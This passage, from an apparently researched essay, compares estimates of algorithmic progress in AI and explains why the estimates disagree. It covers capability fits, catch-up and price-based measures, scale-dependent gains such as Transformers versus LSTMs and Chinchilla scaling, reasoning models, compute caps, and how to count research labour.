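score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − d))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The fitting program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match 1,324 known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

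Neither dates nor compute enter these scores. To get from capability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues used a second equation,

C = k × ln T + b,

in which k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models. The members of a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute, which the 2024 method could not do. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model and found that it rose 0.297 a year at the frontier. An increase of 0.297 in b is worth as much as multiplying T by e^(0.297/0.168), so A grew about 6× a year.

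That figure depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Including the statistical error within each family, the range is 1× to 50×. Twelve models are a small sample for estimating a parameter that appears in an exponent, and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result. The equation also assumes that k stays the same as algorithms improve.

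### Catching up with a known capability

Ho and colleagues left distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, out of this calculation. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. But the teacher had to be trained first, so training both models took 3% more compute than training the teacher alone.

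Whether to count such savings depends on the question, as Aaron Scher argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms make to the best models for a given amount of compute. To estimate when a smaller company could match today's best model, the relevant measure is the catch-up rate, including distillation. Forecasting how good the best models will become requires the frontier rate, which is harder to measure because it involves estimating how an old method would have performed with more compute than anyone gave it.

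Scher measured catch-up by combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each of 13 thresholds on the index, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. In data from 2023 to 2025, the median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and his weighted average was 57-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall a year.

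Scher's median estimate of 16× a year is safer than his weighted average of 57×. The slopes for individual thresholds ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and the highest came from a single threshold, a score of 45. Without that threshold, the weighted average falls to about 25×. One critic suspected that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, large models whose developers had reputedly used compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher excluded both models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

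Other objections still apply. Newer models may have trained more on material that resembles the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, also use extra compute when they run, which T doesn't include. The critic's forecast implied that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would become 13× cheaper over the following year. Scher's implied 20×, so they disagreed less about the size of the drop than about how much of it to call algorithmic progress. Scher's overall estimate was also 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

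### Using prices

Algorithmic progress can be measured from prices, without estimating training compute. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running a model that achieves a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. According to the passages Scher quotes, this cost fell 5–10× a year for frontier models. Part of the fall comes from lower profit margins and part from cheaper chips. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can download and sell access to. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year. For instance, if the price of a given score on open models fell 4.5× in a year and the price of computing fell 1.5×, algorithms would account for 4.5 / 1.5 = 3×.

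The answer depends on how price is measured. Gundlach and colleagues counted the full cost of completing a benchmark, which includes the number of tokens a model produces. Scher also calculated the price per token, which fell much faster, by a median of 37× a year. A lower price per token doesn't necessarily make a task cheaper, because models use different numbers of tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B cost about the same per token as the larger Qwen2.5-72B but used so many more tokens that it cost more to run. The hardware adjustment may also be too small. If the hardware price index reflects only peak speed, improvements in memory are counted as algorithmic progress.

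A bigger problem for the simple model is that these prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, while A is defined by the compute needed to train it. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, which raises T but makes the model cheaper to run. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in running costs, because small models improve whenever their teacher models do. The 3× estimate from prices is therefore weak evidence for the similar figure from pretraining.

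### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Byrnes, on nanochat | Cost of matching GPT-2, 2019–2026, without hardware gains | 1.9× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | – |
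| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, without distillation | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× across thresholds |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57× | 2–30,000× across thresholds |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different amounts of the training process. The 2.7× estimate excludes post-training, which is the further training a model gets after pretraining, for example on human feedback or on problems with answers that a computer can check. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training, without explaining it. If that is right and the gains multiply, the whole process improves about 8× a year. But coverage can't explain all of the difference, because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker included some post-training gains in a 2025 estimate and still got only about 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

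The tests also differ. Loss on Wikipedia text measures the skill that pretraining teaches. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to newer tasks, such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. When developers begin to train for a task, scores on it can rise quickly with little extra compute, and the method counts this as a large gain in efficiency. Scher defends this choice for people who care about the tasks models do now, but it probably overstates progress if the goal is to estimate a long-run average of A.

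Uncertain compute figures also push catch-up estimates upwards, because the method selects the model with the lowest compute at each threshold. A model whose compute is underestimated tenfold is likely to be selected, while one whose compute is overestimated tenfold usually isn't. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× a year, mainly because of wrong compute figures for two models. Short gaps between releases inflate the estimates further. Ho's Epoch AI review gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If a fivefold saving in one month is treated as a trend, the annual rate is 5¹², or about 240 million×.

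Ho nevertheless concluded that progress of several times a year is likely, because different approaches are all consistent with it. He also cited a comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies progress of 2–5× a year. His best guess for the whole process, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he said this guess might change from day to day.

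In the simple model, that interval is too wide to show whether algorithms or compute have contributed more. If training compute grows 5× a year and A grows 10×, effective compute grows 50×, and algorithms account for 59% of the growth on a log scale. If A grows 2× a year instead, they account for 30%, and if it grows 50×, they account for 71%.

### What the residual contains

All of these methods measure A as a residual, the improvement left after removing the effect of compute, so its size is little guide to its causes. Ho illustrated the difficulty with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. DeepSeek-V3 has a different attention mechanism and uses only part of its network for each token (a design called mixture of experts), but it is hard to see how changes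 like these could add up to a million-fold gain. Some of the gap may come from improvements that save more compute at larger scales, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Beren Millidge proposed another explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that most of the progress came from better training data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and process the text heavily and add synthetic data, written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. According to Ho's review, Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Better data was also the largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat, at 8×. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat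 learned from a collection of educational text.

Ho agreed that data matters a lot but was not convinced that it accounts for most of the progress. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. His 2024 paper did attribute most of the gain to more efficient use of data rather than of parameters, but its method can't distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data, and small changes to the fit sometimes reversed the result. He did note that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than improvements that depend on scale.

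If Millidge is right, the effect of better data should depend on how researchers measure performance. Byrnes expects better data to improve results on benchmarks and practical tasks but not the prediction of ordinary text. That would help explain why an estimate of algorithmic progress based on Wikipedia text is 2.7× a year while one based on benchmarks is 6×. The two estimates' intervals overlap too much for the gap to be strong evidence.

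Byrnes also broke down progress since 2018 more broadly. He considers the Transformer a major advance, along with a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Beyond those two, he estimated that all changes to the learning algorithm contributed less than 10×. He attributed perhaps 3× to mixture of experts and 1.5× to five smaller changes combined, and allowed another 2× for anything he had missed. These multiply to 9×, or about 30% a year. He couldn't quantify the contribution of techniques that let models handle longer texts. Code that makes better use of the chips can save a lot at first, but the possible savings are limited.

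This breakdown conflicts with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate compounds to a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes found implausible for algorithms alone. He suspected that some gains were being counted twice. For example, if a company's utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, someone inside might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain. An outsider who assumes a constant 60% has already counted that gain in T. Some readers replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, with slower progress before. Byrnes answered that, in context, the claim still implied at least 3,000× over the seven years.

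Amodei has seen far more of the relevant data than Byrnes, who says he has never trained a large language model and wrote his analysis quickly. Byrnes's factors are best treated as a list of what to measure. He also leaves out training on human feedback and the training behind reasoning models, because he thinks they don't translate neatly into efficiency. Other researchers have translated them by asking how much larger a model would have to be to do as well without them. Ho's review lists compute-equivalent gains of 5× to 30× for individual post-training methods, and about 10× for early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. Leaving these out makes the residual look smaller and slower than it is.

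The breakdown matters for forecasting because the components have different causes. New learning algorithms come from researchers and their experiments. Better data also comes from the experts companies pay to write and check it, and from the compute larger models use to generate it. A model that explains the growth of A only by the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments will wrongly attribute to them improvements that came from spending on data.

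## Testing whether algorithmic gains depend on the amount of compute

The simple product A × T works only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Researchers can test this by training models with an old method and a new one at several scales and measuring the compute-equivalent gain at each. If the gain stays constant, the product is a good approximation.

Gundlach and colleagues make the test precise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (revised 2026) by writing the gain as a function of compute, f(T). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute T, the new method reaches it with T / f(T). An improvement that always halves the compute has f(T) = 2 at every scale. If f changes with T, the improvement is scale-dependent, and A no longer has a single value.

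As a made-up example, suppose a new method has a gain of 10× at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the gain grows as T^0.15:

f(T) = 10 × (T / 10¹⁸)^0.15.

At 10²² FLOP, T is 10,000 times larger, so the gain is 10 × 10,000^0.15, or about 40×. If training compute grows 4× a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4^0.15, or about 1.23, each year. Someone who measures A as a residual will record 23% annual algorithmic progress even if nobody has discovered anything since the method appeared.

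A modeller also has to say whether the old or the new method uses T. In the example, the new method matches a 10²² run of the old one with one-fortieth of the compute. But if the new method uses the full 10²², the old method needs 76 times as much compute to match it, because the gain is larger at that higher budget. Estimates of historical progress usually give the larger figure, since they measure how much compute old methods would need to match recent models.

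### Small improvements in small models

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much it contributed. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

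| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each attention step instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters during training | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
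| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule instead of older ones | Shrinks the training steps over time | under 1.05× |

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, to recreate something like the Transformer of 2017, the modern version was only 1.33× more efficient, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55×. The modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main design for language models before the Transformer, was 7.9×, against a predicted 21.7×. The researchers' explanation is that how well a component works depends on the components around it. A Model T engine might perform worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in exaggerates the modern engine's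 contribution.

The combined figures are uncertain. They come from curves fitted to many training runs, and using individual runs instead changes 1.33× to 2.7× and 7.9× to 5.9×. Either way, they are small compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues add rough estimates from other studies of 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens). That brings the gain over the LSTM to about 76×, or about 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

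### Comparing two scales

Some of the missing progress may come from methods that do little in small models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed sorting improvements by whether their gains depend on compute. They call an advance compute-independent if its gain is similar at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, at low compute but helps a lot at high compute.

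To test the scheme, they trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They divided the number of steps an unmodified model needed to reach a given loss by the number a modified model needed. Two of the methods they classed as compute-dependent change the attention step. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares stored data to save memory.

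| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

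The two compute-dependent methods improved with scale, as the scheme predicts. Their gains in the larger model look too low, because both finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the paper's own definition means a gain of at least 1. But the three methods classed as compute-independent also depended on compute, since their combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model, which used roughly 2.2 times as much. If the gain fell by the same proportion with another 2.2-fold increase, the three methods together would do slight harm, yet developers use them or close relatives in far larger models.

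The two scales are too close together to establish the shape of f. Unlike in the earlier results, the gains in this experiment roughly multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65× for the small model and 1.92× for the large one, both close to the measured values. How much improvements overlap therefore depends on which ones a researcher combines.

### Scaling runs for LSTMs and Transformers

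Gundlach and colleagues tested a wider range. They trained modern Transformers, 2017-style Transformers and LSTMs at a dozen or more sizes each, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they took the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute and fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + a × T^(−α).

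The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. If two designs have the same α, the gain of one over the other is the same at every amount of compute, but if the newer design has a larger α, its gain grows without limit as compute increases.

| Design | α | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
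| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the removable part of the loss by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated a ratio of 20–50 from the translation results in the original Transformer paper, whose models used around 10¹⁹ operations.

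The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 look roughly scale-invariant as a group. Switching optimisers barely changed the exponent either. Earlier studies mostly found that design changes don't affect the exponent, though Droppo and Elibol reported in 2021 that Transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech.

The other scale-dependent change is the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, 100 times the compute meant 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow roughly in step, so that each increases about tenfold for the same increase in compute. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model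 in their paper. The older rule did little harm near the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but the imbalance grew with scale. Using a formula they derived, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from correcting it is about 1.8× for a run of 10²¹ operations, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 7× at 10²³.

### The extrapolated total

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute budget they assign to notable models in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360×.

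| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the older scaling rule | 352× | 72% |
| Correction to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. Their product is 1,309×, the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations. The rounded exponents in the earlier table give about 1,400×. If the LSTM is trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations instead, the same curves imply that a Transformer could match it with about 230 times less compute. A modeller who puts 1,309 into the formula T / f(T) without checking which method uses T could be wrong by a factor of about six.

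The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 2.7× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Their figure of 22,000× is still 6.5 times larger than this total, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. Higher figures from the 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper still circulate. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, quotes 91× for the Transformer at 2017 budgets, while the revised version of the paper gives 77×.

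Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, drew on the literature in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) to reach a higher estimate, that compute-dependent advances had supplied perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The same team estimated compute-dependent gains of 20–50× from the Transformer, 4.8–7× from sparse attention and 7–11× from mixture of experts, and compute-independent gains of about 1.7× each from rotary encoding and layer normalisation. If these gains all multiply, the compute-dependent share is 86–89% on a log scale. That is close to the 88% from the scaling runs, but the lists of advances differ, and Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as scale-invariant.

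### Progress relative to what?

If f depends on T, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers that all use mixture of experts and differ only in compute, which grows 4.1× a year. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer without mixture of experts, which means zero growth.

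Both measurements are correct. A 63% rise when compute grows 4.1× means that the gain over the LSTM grows roughly as T^0.35 (ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 = 0.35). The algorithm stays the same throughout the series, but the gain grows with model size because the LSTM makes poorer use of large amounts of compute.

Under the simple model, a forecaster who uses the LSTM as the baseline would record annual growth of 4.1× in T and 1.63× in A, or 6.7× in effective compute. The product is right for the past, because compute did grow. But if compute stopped growing, the forecaster would still predict 63% annual progress from algorithms, even though the models in the series would not improve at all. Estimates of A therefore need a stated reference method and scale. For forecasting, a recent method is the safer reference.

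Whether algorithms improved more than hardware also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20× in total at 10¹⁶ operations, while a decade of Moore's law gives 32×. Developers with small budgets may therefore have gained more from chips than from algorithms, but those at the frontier gained far more from algorithms.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

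In the scaling runs, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in small models. The size of that advantage at the frontier is much less certain, because the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer run, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations at 40 training tokens per parameter.

Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed at the measured loss for 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is more informative because the second includes curves that no longer match the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so the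 evidence for their large share is stronger than the evidence for the 3,360× figure.

The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it doesn't include the effect of imperfect tuning. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. A better training recipe for large LSTMs could narrow the gap further. The estimate for Chinchilla scaling has a different weakness. It assumes that developers followed the two published rules, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

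The study also included no experiments on data, so it can't test Millidge's claim that better data explains most algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in training efficiency, though its creators claimed 10× for their own new dataset. Gains from better data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps at low compute but less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all, so f for filtering falls with T.

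The gain from mixture of experts may instead grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant 2×, but Forethought points to two papers that found such growth, one estimating a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the extrapolated total gain to nearly 12,000× and the scale-dependent share to 97%.

### DeepSeek-V3 and reasoning models

Some of the best-known evidence for algorithmic progress comes from comparing finished models at a single scale, which can't show whether a gain depends on compute. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which are more powerful, and performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Sanderson and colleagues treat the ratio of GPU-hours as a gain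 of about 11×.

That 11× combines several effects. It measures chip time, not operations, and DeepSeek trained partly with low-precision numbers, which raise T rather than A. The training data also differed, and some people doubt the reported hours. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on hardware can't stop progress entirely. But Josephson notes that the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent, and 2.788 million hours equals about 320 chips running for a year. The example shows that a developer can come close to the frontier with a fraction of the usual compute, but not how much the same methods would help someone with a thousandth of it.

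Reasoning models raise another difficulty because their gain depends on compute that T leaves out. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates a gain of about 10× for early reasoning models by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain to the improvement from the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

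A reasoning model uses more compute each time someone uses it, whereas giving GPT-4o ten times the pretraining would use more compute only once, during training. Treating the 10× as an ordinary rise in A leaves out the extra compute at run time. A more accurate model of AI progress would make capability depend on both training compute and the compute used per answer.

Forethought thinks the reasoning gain probably grows with T, but nobody has measured this. Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so a model that almost never succeeds learns very little. With 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will solve fewer than 1% of problems, while one that succeeds once in ten will solve nearly all of them. Small models trained this way also stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought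 regards this evidence as only suggestive.

### What happens if compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative to the simple product:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Here capability (C) is an index proportional to effective compute, and algorithms (A) and compute (T) are in comparable units. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 50 lifts capability to 50 × 50 = 2,500. While T is below A, capability equals T², so doubling compute quadruples capability. An analyst who assumed C = A × T would attribute half of that growth, on a log scale, to algorithms.

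Cunningham and colleagues say that the scaling runs show "conclusively" that the simple product is wrong. That is fair for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, but the evidence is much weaker for their alternative, which they present only as an extreme case. In their alternative, measured efficiency rises in proportion to T, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises roughly as T^0.35. An intermediate model multiplies A × T by (T / T₀)^0.35, where T₀ is a reference scale. Tenfold more compute then gives about 22 times the effective compute, compared with 10 times under the simple product and 100 times under their alternative.

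These equations can fit the same history but predict different futures if compute stays fixed. The table gives an example with T held constant for five years.

| Assumption | Annual gain | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| C = A × T, with A still growing at the 2.7× estimated for pretraining | 2.7× | 143× |
| Researchers find only scale-invariant improvements, at the 2017–2023 pace | 1.17× | 2.2× |
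| C = min(A, T) × T, with T below A | none | 1× |

The middle row spreads the 2.6× gain from scale-invariant improvements over six years. It assumes that nobody finds another architecture that improves on earlier ones as much as the Transformer did. Such a scale-dependent discovery could bring a large gain even at fixed compute. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave an estimated 77× gain at 2017 budgets. But the gain would come only once and would not grow while compute stayed fixed.

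Cunningham and colleagues also question whether the past is a good guide here. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, which they couldn't have tested. If compute stopped growing, they might instead look for ways to get more out of the compute they had, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. It implies that progress would slow less than the last two rows suggest, but no experiment has measured by how much.

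Compute also affects which methods researchers notice. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of AI-driven acceleration, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson also pointed out that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer organisations could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. If Josephson is right, researchers could discover more with compute frozen at today's level than with compute frozen at the 2017 level. Forethought argues that very large compute budgets might open up methods unlike any known now, so past rates of progress at fixed compute could underestimate future progress as well as overestimate it.

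The choice of equation matters for policy. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. After five years at that rate, a capped run would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations using today's methods, which is why the proposal also restricts algorithmic research. At 1.17× a year, it would match a run of only 2.2 × 10²⁴, and the cap would depend much less on limits on research. Holding algorithms back while letting compute grow becomes harder if gains depend on scale, because with enough compute even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

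## Measuring human effort and the returns to research

A model that explains the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A, needs a measure of human work as well as compute. The two roles Brundage identifies for human effort belong in different parts of such a model. Effort spent getting one system to perform is an input to that result, like the compute used to train the system, while effort spent inventing algorithms makes A grow.

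### Helping a system to perform

Suppose two programs reach the same average score on 50 Atari games. An expert spends a week tuning the first program for each game, while the second uses one set of settings throughout, as DQN did. The first program took 50 weeks of expert time that the second didn't need, and a 51st game will take another week. Brundage's rule is that less help, or less skilled help, means more progress, because anyone who wants to use the system for something new may need that help again.

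Brundage and five co-authors later turned this idea into a way of accounting for costs. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, list eight resources that a system may use: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, "manipulation" (hands-on human work), computation, network facilities and time. They also separate the system cost, which developers pay once, from the application cost, which someone pays for each new user or task. If every application costs the same, then

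total cost = system cost + number of applications × application cost.

Speech recognition is one example. Early systems took hours of customisation for each user, and later ones took none. Suppose, for illustration, that an early system takes 1,000 hours of human work to build and 3 hours per user, while a later one takes 5,000 hours to build and nothing per user. The early system takes less total work for up to 1,333 users, but at 10,000 users it takes 31,000 hours, compared with 5,000 for the later one.

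Human help is easy to miscount. A modeller could count labelled examples as data or as manipulation, but must not count them as both. Some of the work may also move to people outside the company. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that automated phone lines cut the cost of customer service partly by taking up customers' time.

Published papers often leave out how much human effort a system needed. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked the papers behind 20 Atari-playing systems and found that only two, including DQN's, reported the human manipulation involved. The papers on AlphaGo and its successors gave more information, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues measured human help for those programs by the Elo rating of the players whose games a program had learned from. AlphaGo Zero used less human help and less computation than the version that beat Fan Hui, and it was a stronger player.

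Cunningham and colleagues found only minimal estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and suggest building partial ones from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Surge AI's revenue shows that the total is large, but revenue is a poor measure of human effort. If a supplier's revenue triples while it switches to specialists who charge twice as much per hour, the hours worked have risen by only 50%. Revenue also doesn't separate data that teaches a model one task, which is like tuning a program for a single Atari game, from data that improves the model generally.

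### Counting researchers

Headcount is the easiest measure to obtain for the people who invent algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2–3× a year from 2023 to 2025. They give the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, based on Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

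Company headcounts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took theirs from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, so they had to assume a constant ratio between the two groups. If a company triples its staff while the research share falls from 60% to 40%, its number of researchers only doubles. Headcount also leaves out any research done by AI tools.

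Estimates of how fast research effort is growing also depend on who is counted. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) discusses whether a study of chess programs should count only the people working on the best ones or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from a lower base. It also includes people who were already in the field, since a scientist who moves from a university to OpenAI raises OpenAI's headcount but not the world's. A growth rate of 2–3× a year at a few companies may therefore be too high to use in a model of the whole field.

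Headcount also gives a new graduate and a leading scientist equal weight. Brundage's quality-adjusted research years would avoid this. Suppose a company has 100 experienced researchers and hires 200 beginners, each half as productive. Its headcount triples, but its quality-adjusted effort only doubles. The weights are hard to find, since nobody has a direct measure of each researcher's productivity.

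Wages can serve as the weights if better researchers earn proportionally more. Dividing a company's total pay by the going wage for one standard grade of researcher gives an adjusted headcount. If total pay triples and that wage rises 1.5×, research labour has doubled. But higher spending can bid up wages without adding any research, and the last person hired may be less productive than the average. The data for AI companies are also patchy. Whitfill and Wu had financial statements with staff costs for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They estimated most other wages from job adverts, salary websites and news reports.

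A broader measure tracks the growth of research effort, R, rather than of researchers alone. It takes all research spending, including compute, and removes the effect of changing prices. Suppose spending quadruples in a year, with half going on staff whose pay rises 10% and half on compute whose price falls by a third. The price index is the square root of 1.10 × 0.67, or 0.86, so effort grows by a factor of 4 / 0.86, or about 4.7. Adjusting for wages alone would give 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues say no existing price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. They also found no public series of research spending over time.

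### The salary share of development cost

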